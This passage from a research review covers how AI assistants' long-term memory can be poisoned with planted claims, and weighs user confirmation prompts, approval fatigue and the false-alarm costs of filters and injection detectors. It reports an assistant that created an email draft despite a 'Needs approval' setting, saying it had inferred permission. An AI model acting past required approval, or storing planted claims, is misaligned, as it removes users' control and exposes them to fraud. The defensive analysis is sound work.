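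Participants' earlier answers also predicted their later ones poorly. Before the task, they had said how they wanted the assistant to handle some of the same actions. Under their own rules, they were later asked to approve or reject 56 actions that they had said it should never take, and they approved 24. The people in Zhang and colleagues' interviews who asked for more control might use it just as inconsistently.

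Yan can't explain why people who wrote rules approved more. These people were asked only about actions they had chosen to be asked about, so the approval rates aren't strictly comparable. Yan also added people to this group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

The first two groups can be compared more fairly because everyone in them had to decide about all seven overreach actions. These actions accounted for seven of the 18 prompts in the first group and seven of the ten in the second. The second group refused slightly less overreach than the first, although it should have refused more if people judged each request more carefully when they received fewer. The session was short, so the benefit of fewer prompts may not have had time to appear, but the result does not support the idea that asking less often is enough to improve the answers.

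In the cost model's worked example, asking and blocking were equally good when r was 0.54. Here r was about 0.60 for people who approved every action and 0.33 for people who had written rules. These aren't rates for attacks, because nobody was trying to deceive the participants and some of the overreach was harmless or even helpful, such as a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which at least 84% of people in every group approved. The participants also had none of their own money or private messages at stake. People might be more careful with a real request to save a stranger's bank details, but they might not be with a plausible claim about a travel agency.

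### When people stop reading

A short simulated day can't show how people respond after months of prompts. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners with longer experience and then surveyed 115. Their assistants ask permission before actions such as changing files or running commands. Of the 107 people who answered the permission questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after finding that the requests were all similar.

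These figures are self-reported, so the true ones are probably worse. Still, about 77% of the practitioners said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Time pressure made people less careful. One interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work described reading nothing and only testing whether the result worked.

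*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding assistants misusing files. Most came from public bug trackers. They covered confirmed damage, such as deleted home directories, as well as attacks that researchers had demonstrated and weaknesses that hadn't yet done harm. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of those, assistants ran with automatic approval, and in 31, a prompt didn't tell the user enough to make a sensible decision. A few involved both.

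The 80 cases happened partly because people were asked too often. Zhong and colleagues explain that some people turn prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them in a single session. Asking less often wouldn't prevent the 31 cases, which have a different cause. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. A memory request that said only "Update your travel preferences?" would have the same fault, because it wouldn't show what the update was.

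The 105 cases don't show how often approval fails, because people report damage but have little reason to report a prompt that prevented it. File damage is also easier to notice than a false memory. In the reports that recorded whether the user noticed the damage, 83% of users noticed it immediately, but someone who wrongly approves an entry about ABC Travel Support may see no effect until a flight is cancelled months later.

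Fatigue should be less of a problem for memory as long as confirmation requests stay as rare as the memory updates Zaman and Hoque counted. But if an assistant asked about every detail it extracted in the background, people could soon stop reading the requests.

Researchers studied this problem in web browsers before AI assistants existed. Salerno and colleagues cite research showing that a warning's presentation affects how people respond, including Akhawe and Felt's large 2013 field study of browser security warnings. They also cite evidence that people pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly. Careless approval is therefore partly a result of design, which developers can change.

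Past approvals are also a poor guide to what a user wants. Salerno and colleagues warn that someone who keeps clicking "allow" may be tired or in a hurry, so software shouldn't treat those clicks as permission to decide alone next time. If an assistant's memory contains a note to stop asking, one impatient moment can become that kind of permission.

### What makes a request answerable

Suppose the assistant asks, "Save to memory: ABC Travel Support is the official emergency booking provider?" This gives the user little basis for deciding. It would be better if the assistant also explained that the claim comes from a weather page the user opened that morning, that the profile names the company portal for all bookings, and that saving the claim would lead the assistant to recommend the agency if a flight were cancelled. The user could then keep the old entry, accept the new one, or leave the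 claim unused until they had checked it, and could change the decision later.

Nobody has tested such a request against memory poisoning, but there is some evidence for its parts, and the best is for showing the old entry beside the new one. In Vaithilingam and colleagues' experiment, all but one participant relied heavily on SemanticCommit's explanations to understand why two items conflicted. One participant said an explanation made them reconsider a part of the document they would otherwise have ignored.

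However, a model wrote those explanations, and in an attack that model would have read the attacker's text. Its account of the conflict might repeat the word "official" or give a persuasive reason for accepting the change. A safer design would have ordinary software fill in a fixed form with the old entry, the proposed entry and the name of the source. The user could open a quotation from the page for more detail.

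The source matters because it shows users that they didn't make the claim themselves. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, people looked more closely at unexpected requests. Someone who only wanted a weather forecast should find it odd that the page mentions travel agencies.

A request should also state the consequence, but a clear description isn't enough. In Yan's experiment, every prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, yet people still approved at least 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. They had to work out for themselves whether the task required the action. A memory request could make this easier by including, for example, a reminder that the user had asked only for a summary.

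Each addition gives the user more to read. About 42% of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey sometimes cut short or skipped the assistant's explanation of its work because they were short of time, tired or given too much information. A request to confirm a memory should therefore fit in a few lines, with further detail available on demand.

### Changes that users can undo

If a change is easy to undo, the assistant can ask about it later or not at all. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS on this principle. It keeps all of an assistant's changes separate from the original files until the user reviews the changes together and accepts or rejects them. The assistant can reverse its own mistakes, but can't accept its changes on the user's behalf. The system interrupts the user only for actions that nobody can undo, such as reading a secret key.

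Assistants using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the changes looked to the assistant like part of the task, but the changes were still waiting for the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, assistants succeeded about 99% of the time, as often as without YoloFS, and needed less input from the user.

A pending memory could also wait, like the quarantined entries described earlier, until the user reviewed it with a few others. This would suit entries with no immediate use, such as a new favourite restaurant. But if the user has already paid ABC Travel Support, removing the entry won't bring the money back. The assistant should therefore ask before first using a pending entry for something irreversible. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. A countdown would be a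 poor way to approve memories, though, because a user away from the screen would accept the entry by default.

Refusals also need a clear meaning. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from a coding assistant, which then stopped asking and continued the task in a different way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach still respected the refusals. Similarly, an assistant might drop the claim about ABC Travel Support after a refusal, then find it on another page and store it in slightly different words. Letting the user choose between "don't save this now" and "this is false" would make clear whether the assistant should keep watching for the claim.

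### What current products offer

Approval prompts are already common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 commercial and open-source systems as of April 2026 and found such prompts in 15. None of the 21 let users label how much they trusted a source of data. The researchers think this is because such labels don't match how people think about information. Reading a line such as "from a weather page you opened today" takes much less effort, since users don't have to classify anything.

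Wang and colleagues also argue that human approval is more reliable than automated judgement, and cite its wide use in products as evidence. Wide use is weak evidence of reliability, given how much overreach Yan's participants approved. Wang and colleagues' better argument is that even an improved model can't know facts that appear nowhere in its input. For example, only the user knows whether they have moved to Bristol.

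In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five products in May and June 2026: Claude, Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and OpenAI's Codex. ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every action that had a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings and could use Gmail without asking.

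An assistant may not ask for confirmation even when its settings appear to require it. Claude once created an email draft without asking, although its permissions were set to "Needs approval". When the researchers asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They found no way to turn this behaviour off except by blocking the tool completely. If an assistant handled memory the same way, it would sometimes decide for itself whether the user had already agreed to an entry, and an attacker could try to influence that decision.

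Permissions were also sometimes hard to undo. Once Claude Cowork had permission to read or delete files in a folder, Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw it within the app. New sessions started without it, but reopened sessions kept it. Of the 21 research designs they reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Products handle memory better, since users can usually delete entries. But ChatGPT's "Sources" panel, which comes closest to showing where a memory came from, appears only after the memory may have influenced a reply.

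### When the user was deceived first

All of this assumes that an attentive user can give a useful answer, but the user may already have been deceived. Suppose they have received an email, apparently from their employer's travel department, announcing that ABC Travel Support now handles emergencies. If the assistant reads the same email, notices that it conflicts with the portal and asks the user to confirm the change, the user may read the request carefully and still say yes because they believe the email.

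Neither Yan nor Vaithilingam and colleagues tested this case, but simple probability shows why the answer doesn't help. The odds that an entry is planted, after the user has said yes, are

odds after yes = odds before × P(yes if planted) / P(yes if honest)

In the earlier worked example, a flagged entry had a 2.9% chance of being planted. Participants in Yan's experiment who decided about every action approved 40% of the overreaching actions and 94% of the necessary ones. If people judged memories equally well, a user's approval would reduce the chance that such an entry was planted to about 1.3%. But if the user believes the attacker's email, they are as likely to approve the planted entry as an honest one, so their approval leaves the chance at 2.9%.

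A wrongly confirmed entry can do more harm than one added unnoticed, especially if the assistant now records the user as its source. A safer record would keep the email as the source and note the date the user approved the entry. If the email later turned out to be fraudulent, software could find every entry that depended on it, including those the user had approved.

Developers can rely on users' confirmation more for some subjects than for others. Users know best whether they eat meat or prefer an aisle seat, and an outsider would find it hard to deceive them about either. They know much less about their employer's suppliers or a contractor's new bank account, so they may sincerely confirm something false. An attacker who wants money is more likely to target these less familiar subjects.

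For those entries, the assistant could ask how the user knows. If the user answers "I got an email about it", the user's belief and the entry may have the same origin. The assistant could then look for independent evidence, such as the company's travel directory or a phone number saved in the profile before the email arrived. Asking again just before payment wouldn't help by itself, because the user would still believe the email. A company could instead require a second person who hasn't relied on the same email to approve the first payment to a new supplier.

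The assistant itself can also have misled the user. Suppose it stored the claim about ABC Travel Support last month without asking and recommended the agency, and the user booked a trip. If it now asks whether the user books emergencies through ABC Travel Support, the user can truthfully answer yes, but this doesn't confirm that the agency is the official provider. The confirmation request should therefore mention that the user first heard of the agency from the assistant, which got the name from a web page.

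## What the defences cost when nobody is attacking

A user notices when an assistant asks for confirmation, but may never notice a filter or a check at retrieval, or the mistakes either one makes. Most of those mistakes affect legitimate information, because almost everything an assistant reads is legitimate. A small loss on each ordinary turn could therefore outweigh a large improvement in stopping attacks.

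Karunanidhi (2026) points out in *Utility Under Attack* that the attack success rate doesn't distinguish a memory that resisted an attack from one that the attack made useless, and that it doesn't measure the harm a defence does when nobody is attacking. False alarm rates are more informative, but researchers often measure them on harmless texts chosen to provoke mistakes. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors this way and warns that its rates aren't estimates for everyday use. To measure the harm in everyday use, researchers have to run the defences on ordinary conversation.

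### Four defences on ordinary conversation

Pritom Bhowmik did this in *The Price of Safety* (current version September 2026). He tested simple versions of four defences: phrase matching, a provenance rule, a model-based filter that reads each turn before storage, and a retrieval check that uses a language model to assess each retrieved memory and withhold any it rates as untrustworthy.

Bhowmik used the first 150 turns of five conversations from LoCoMo, the test of recall over long conversations, and 255 questions about them. Of these questions, 200 asked for a fact, and 55 asked about something the conversation didn't support, so the assistant should have declined to answer. He tested each of the four defences alone, all four together, and an assistant with no defence, running each setup three times. The same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote the memories, answered the questions and made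 the judgements for the defences. A question counted as correct if the assistant got it right in at least two of the three runs.

The table gives totals for the three runs. The last column shows the change in accuracy on the 200 factual questions, with 95% intervals for the defences that removed something.

| Defence | Items checked | Honest items removed | Extra tokens | Change in accuracy, in points |
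|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 2,250 turns | 0 | 0% | +0.7 |
| Provenance rule | 2,250 turns | 0 | 0% | +0.8 |
| Model-based filter | 2,250 turns | 9 (0.4%) | 1.5% | +4.7 (+0.4 to +9.1) |
| Retrieval check | 7,650 retrieved memories | 169 (2.2%) | 3.0% | +0.6 (−2.6 to +3.8) |
| All four | Both | 9 turns (0.4%) and 101 memories (1.3%) | 4.5% | +4.7 (+0.1 to +9.4) |

Developers usually pay for each token, a word or part of a word, that a model processes. The filter needs one extra call to the model per turn, and the retrieval check needs one per retrieved memory, or ten per question. Running all four defences cost about as much as the filter and the retrieval check added together.

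None of the defences detectably reduced accuracy, and none affected how often the assistant declined the 55 unanswerable questions. Torres and colleagues likewise found that AM-Sentry hardly changed ordinary performance.

The filter's apparent gain of 4.7 points is probably not a real benefit. Blocking a turn changes how the assistant writes its later memories, so the assistants with and without the filter answered from different stores. In one conversation, only 31% of the answers matched those of the undefended assistant word for word. Different stores can produce large differences in accuracy even when a defence removes nothing. On one conversation, accuracy was 6 points higher with phrase matching and 9 points higher with the provenance rule, although neither removed anything. Such differences arose partly because the memory system, Mem0, includes the current date in its instructions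 to the model, so it can store different memories from the same conversation on different days. Bhowmik held the date constant for the stores he rebuilt.

### Withheld memories and correct answers

The retrieval check withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions, but only four answers to factual questions changed from right to wrong, and six changed from wrong to right. To find out why, Bhowmik had an outside annotator examine 50 of the withheld memories without seeing how the answers had turned out. The annotator was unsure about four, which Bhowmik decided himself. Only two of the 50 contained anything that justified withholding them.

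Of the other 48, 22 were irrelevant to the question, so losing them did no harm. The remaining 26 were relevant, but the undefended assistant answered correctly and the defended one incorrectly in only three of those cases. The assistant retrieved ten memories for each question, and another one may have contained the same fact. It also got only about 62% of the factual questions right without any defence, so some of the 26 answers may have been wrong even with the memory.

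The experiment was also too small to detect a modest loss. The 95% intervals extend 2.4 to 4.6 points on either side of the estimates, and the interval for the retrieval check includes a true loss of 2.6 points. At that rate, someone who asks 50 questions a week would get about one more wrong answer, which could matter if the question was about medicine or a payment.

The retrieval check makes more mistakes than the filter partly because it has less context. The filter reads a whole turn, while the check reads only a short extracted memory, without the user's question or the turn the memory came from. For example, a note that "the travel agency changed in March" might look suspicious alone but sensible beside the user's announcement. The check also judges a memory again each time the assistant retrieves it. It withheld each memory it blocked 2.4 times on average, so it can mistakenly keep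 the same fact from the user repeatedly.

Bhowmik suggests giving the check both the question and the original turn, but hasn't tested this. It would use more tokens and require the assistant to keep the original turn, or at least a link to it.

### What a provenance rule can cost

The provenance rule removed nothing because LoCoMo doesn't record where each turn came from, so the rule had no sources to compare. Its zero false alarms are therefore no evidence that provenance rules are harmless in practice. Phrase matching also had zero false alarms, which is slightly stronger evidence because that check did run, but a user who pastes in example phishing emails for work would probably trigger it.

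Karunanidhi tested a provenance rule on material with labelled sources. The rule ranks retrieved memories by how closely they match the question and by whether they come from a trusted source. Leaving out any other parts of the score, the stronger of two settings works like this:

score = 0.45 × similarity − 0.245 (if the source is untrusted)

An untrusted memory that matches the question perfectly (a similarity of 1) scores 0.205. A trusted memory needs a similarity of only about 0.46 to score higher. The rule is meant to prefer trusted sources, but at this setting it nearly always excludes untrusted ones.

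Whether that matters depends on where the user's useful information comes from. When most of the untrusted material was harmless but the answers came from trusted sources, the rule raised accuracy under attack from 31.7% to 70.0%. When the true answers came from untrusted sources, the assistant retrieved none of the memories it needed for any of the 120 questions, and its accuracy was 4.2%. Much of the useful information in a real profile might come from untrusted sources, since airlines, clinics and employers send news by email.

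The weaker setting, which Karunanidhi's own software originally used, gave no detectable protection. He found no setting between the two that would resist attacks without shutting out harmless material from untrusted sources. He proposes limiting how many of the retrieved memories can come from untrusted sources, instead of lowering those memories' scores, but he hasn't built this.

A provenance rule can interfere less with ordinary tasks if it allows an entry's authority to be raised later. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes a rule that ties an entry's authority to its source but can raise it when other evidence supports the entry. For example, an employer's email about a new travel agency could start with little authority and gain more once the company directory lists the same agency. Assistants completed 264 of 384 ordinary tasks both with the rule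 and without it. Removing the option to raise an entry's authority lowered performance. The option only helps if supporting evidence exists and the assistant can reach it.

### A loss that came mostly from changing the model

An earlier version of *The Price of Safety* reported that the retrieval check reduced accuracy by 4.4 points. Bhowmik later discovered that the comparison was unfair because the two assistants had used different models. The undefended assistant had answered with Gemini, while GPT-4o-mini had judged the memories and written the answers for the assistant with the check. No call had failed, and all the numbers had looked plausible.

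To separate the two effects, he ran GPT-4o-mini without any defence on the undefended assistant's memories:

−4.4 (reported loss) = −2.9 (change of model) − 1.5 (retrieval check)

Changing the model therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the reported loss, although neither that part nor the remainder could be distinguished from zero by itself. When both conditions used Gemini, the check's effect was +0.6 points.

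The earlier version also gave a false alarm rate of 33.6% for the retrieval check, compared with 2.2% now. Some of that difference may come from the model too, so the 2.2% rate may not apply to other models. Differences between models can easily hide the effect of a defence. In *MemPoison*, accuracy on ordinary tasks with no defence ranged from 91.2% to 97.1% across ten models, while most of the defences hardly changed accuracy.

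### What the rates mean for a week of use

If a user and an assistant exchange 700 turns in a week, and 50 of the user's questions draw on memory, then at Bhowmik's rates the filter would block about three turns (0.4% of 700) and the retrieval check would withhold at least one memory from about seven answers (14.9% of 50). In the test with all four defences running, the check withheld fewer memories, and at that rate about four answers would be missing at least one.

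Few of these answers would be wrong as a result. The assistant would retrieve about 500 memories during the week and withhold about 11. In the audit, three of 50 withheld memories coincided with an answer going from right to wrong. At that rate, the assistant would have less than one such error a week.

These figures are calculated from one small study, and nobody has observed them in real use. The filter's 0.4% false-alarm rate comes from three different turns, which it blocked in every run. If each turn had the same independent chance of a false alarm, the true rate could be from about 0.1% to 1.2%, or from less than one blocked turn a week to about eight. The retrieval check's rate ranged from 0% to 4.0% in individual runs, so some users could lose much more than others.

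Blocking three turns might be reasonable if the filter protected the user well, but Bhowmik tested no attacks, so he can't tell how well it would. If the filter caught 90% of planted turns and attackers planted 1 turn in 1,000, about 18% of the turns it blocked would be planted. With the costs in the earlier worked example, blocking would then be clearly better than accepting or asking.

### Why an older detector did much more damage

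*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which Bhowmik also cites, found that a defence can do far more harm. It tested assistants on 97 tasks involving email, calendars, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack. GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, succeeded on 69.0% of ordinary tasks. Adding a prompt injection detector made by the company ProtectAI reduced that to 41.5%.

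The detector reduced the attack success rate to about 8%, but under attack the assistant completed only 21.1% of its users' tasks with the detector, compared with 50.0% without it. In contrast, repeating the user's request after each tool result raised success on ordinary tasks to 85.5%, perhaps because it reminded the model what to do.

The detector did so much damage partly because a single false alarm ended the whole task. In Bhowmik's study, a blocked turn simply didn't enter memory, and the assistant carried on. A task also gives a detector several chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags a share f of tool results, and a task involves n results, the share of tasks it stops is

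1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

as long as the mistakes are independent. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured f by repeating the correct tool calls for a later version of the *AgentDojo* tasks with no attack. The ProtectAI detector flagged 30.1% of the 339 harmless results. With about 3.5 results per task, the formula predicts that it would stop 71% of tasks, and Liu counted 69.1%. That would leave fewer successful tasks than Debenedetti and colleagues found, possibly because the tasks had changed and GPT-4o didn't always make the same calls. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector would stop only about 3% of tasks.

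False alarm rates also varied with the kind of text. In Liu's tests, the ProtectAI detector flagged 1.2% of ordinary business emails and 0.5% of web pages. Many tool results are instead lists, records or short confirmations. PIGuard, another detector, flagged 29.5% of the harmless tool results, and gave the message "Password updated." the highest possible score for an attack. It had flagged only 0.3% of harmless texts in Dash and colleagues' tests. A developer therefore can't assume that a false alarm rate measured on one kind of text will hold for another. Candidate memory entries are usually short extracted sentences, so a filter for them needs its own test on honest entries from the product where it will run.

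Detectors have improved since 2024. Liu found that a Horizon-Labs detector flagged none of the harmless *AgentDojo* results, while Wolf Defender flagged 0.9% and would have stopped 3.1% of tasks. When set to flag 1% of harmless results, each caught more than 70% of the planted instructions. But those instructions were explicit commands, which detectors tend to catch more easily than false statements.

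### Costs that these experiments leave out

Neither Bhowmik nor Debenedetti and colleagues reported how much longer users would wait for an answer. Bhowmik left out times because limits on how often he could call the models had distorted them. A filter can run after the assistant has replied, but a retrieval check has to finish before the reply. Bhowmik's check makes ten calls to a model for each question. If the calls run at the same time, the user waits about as long as the slowest one takes, but if they run one after another, the delay could be obvious.

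The experiments also had no users to interrupt. If the assistant asked about each turn or memory instead of silently removing it, the user would get up to 14 questions in the week described above, all about honest information. Answering them would take time, as it did for Yan's participants.

A missing update can do more harm than a missing detail. If a filter blocks the message in which a user gives a new address, the profile keeps the old one, and the assistant may go on using it with confidence. An accuracy score counts each wrong answer equally, whether it leads to a poor restaurant suggestion or a medicine delivered to the wrong house. Repeating the message may not help, because Bhowmik's filter blocked the same three turns each time.

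Genuine changes of mind may be especially likely to cause such errors, because they contradict the profile. Three blocked turns are too few to show whether this happens often. A better test would use conversations full of genuine changes, like the moves and new jobs in *MemConflict*, and count how many of these changes each defence blocks, withholds or queries. It could also count the days until the profile is correct again.
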